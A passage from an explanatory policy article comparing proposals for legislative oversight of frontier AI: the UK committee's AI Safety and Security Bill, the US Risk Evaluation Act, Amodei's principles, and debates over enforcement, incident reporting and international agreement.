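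Britain has no law like these. In *Guardrails for growth*, which followed its October hearing with developers, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps. Four concern information: access to models, independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and incident reports. Three concern control over training and internal use, over release, and over models that developers can't recall once copied. The others are undefined limits on harm, weak liability and poor protection for whistleblowers.

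The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Developers of high-risk systems would have to provide evidence for their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The regulator could pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. These powers go beyond those in SB 53, which lets officials penalise a developer but not stop a model.

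MPs also rejected the idea that developers should decide how much danger the public accepts, writing that such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. MPs would then have a minister to question about a threshold, which they don't have when Anthropic sets it.

The arrangement would work only if MPs could see AISI's evidence, which ministers largely control. The committee believes Parliament is entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. The bill could guarantee this by requiring the government to publish AISI's advice, with redactions, whenever a minister sets or changes a limit.

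The oversight body that the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed in September would also be able to test systems before release and withdraw risky ones. The government was due to reply to the committee by 14 November 2026, according to *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026).

Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. He hopes countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that AISI would publish proposed technical standards for discussion before the summit.

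Burnham's approach has a practical basis, because most advanced models come from the United States and China, and the committee concedes that their makers are outside British jurisdiction. But the committee argues that seeking international agreement must not delay protections at home. New York's law is an example of how to act sooner, since it covers models that operate in the state, wherever the developer trained them. Britain could do the same for the commercial services that most people use, but it could do much less about a Chinese model that anyone can download.

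### What Congress could pass

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing advanced models without taking part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which would give legislators a formal role in deciding what to do with the test results. Congress has not passed the bill.

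Developers have made proposals too. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests and let the government block or delay dangerous releases, Quartz (2026) reported. On 30 November Amodei (2026) set out five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a pace of development that safety work can match.

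InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, though Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. Companies that complied would remain liable for harm, and states could pass stricter laws than the federal government. None of the five principles concerns what Congress itself would see.

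The table compares these ideas with two others that give legislators a larger part.

| Proposal | Who would receive the information | Role for the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| British committee's bill | Regulator, independent evaluators and AISI | Questions ministers about the limits they set |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Receives a plan for permanent oversight |
| Amodei's outline | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | None specified |
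| Burnham's principles | Governments and the public | None specified |
| Incident reporting to Congress | Congress | Receives reports directly |
| Australian committee's plan | Regulator and independent evaluators | Standing parliamentary committee on AI |

Incident reporting to Congress may also be among the easier measures to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that it could win more than two-thirds of both chambers, which it might need to override a veto from President Trump. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, so an override would take eleven Republican senators and as many as 40 House Republicans. Ending a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote, takes 60 senators and so would require four Republicans. Wiblin also notes that members could attach AI rules to bills Congress has to pass anyway.

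### Objections to mandatory rules

Trump argues that strict rules would slow American companies and help China catch up, InfoCom reported. Amodei's answer is to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies keep a large enough lead to take more care. His plan depends on the controls working, and senators have recently been asking how Nvidia's chips reached China despite them.

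Some in the technology industry object that a law written for finished products won't fit AI, because developers update it constantly. The British committee's requirement for reassessment after material changes deals with much of this problem. Ludlam and colleagues say a single regulator might not understand every industry that uses AI. This matters less for a regulator that oversees a handful of developers than for one that covers every use of AI.

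It's also hard to write good definitions while experts disagree about the risks. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disputes over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. California accepts that its definitions will become outdated and requires annual advice to the legislature on updating them, so members will at least know when officials think the law is out of date.

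Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require government tests before release. The testers could not block a model, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could release it. The institute concluded that the rule would bind developers only as far as the agency could keep up with testing. The US testing centre has little funding, but legislators control budgets, so they can fix that shortfall more directly than they can fix a developer's safety framework.

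Other critics think the proposals are too weak. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. The blogger thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Mandatory reports can't settle that dispute, but they would give both sides better evidence about how quickly the models are improving.

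Compulsory reporting could also make companies less candid if their reports can lead to fines. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has proposed a partial remedy. According to the law firm Piper Alderman, regulators could not base penalties on information that companies were compelled to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. Any law that protects reports in this way should state that legislative committees may still read them, because officials could otherwise cite the protection as a reason to withhold them.
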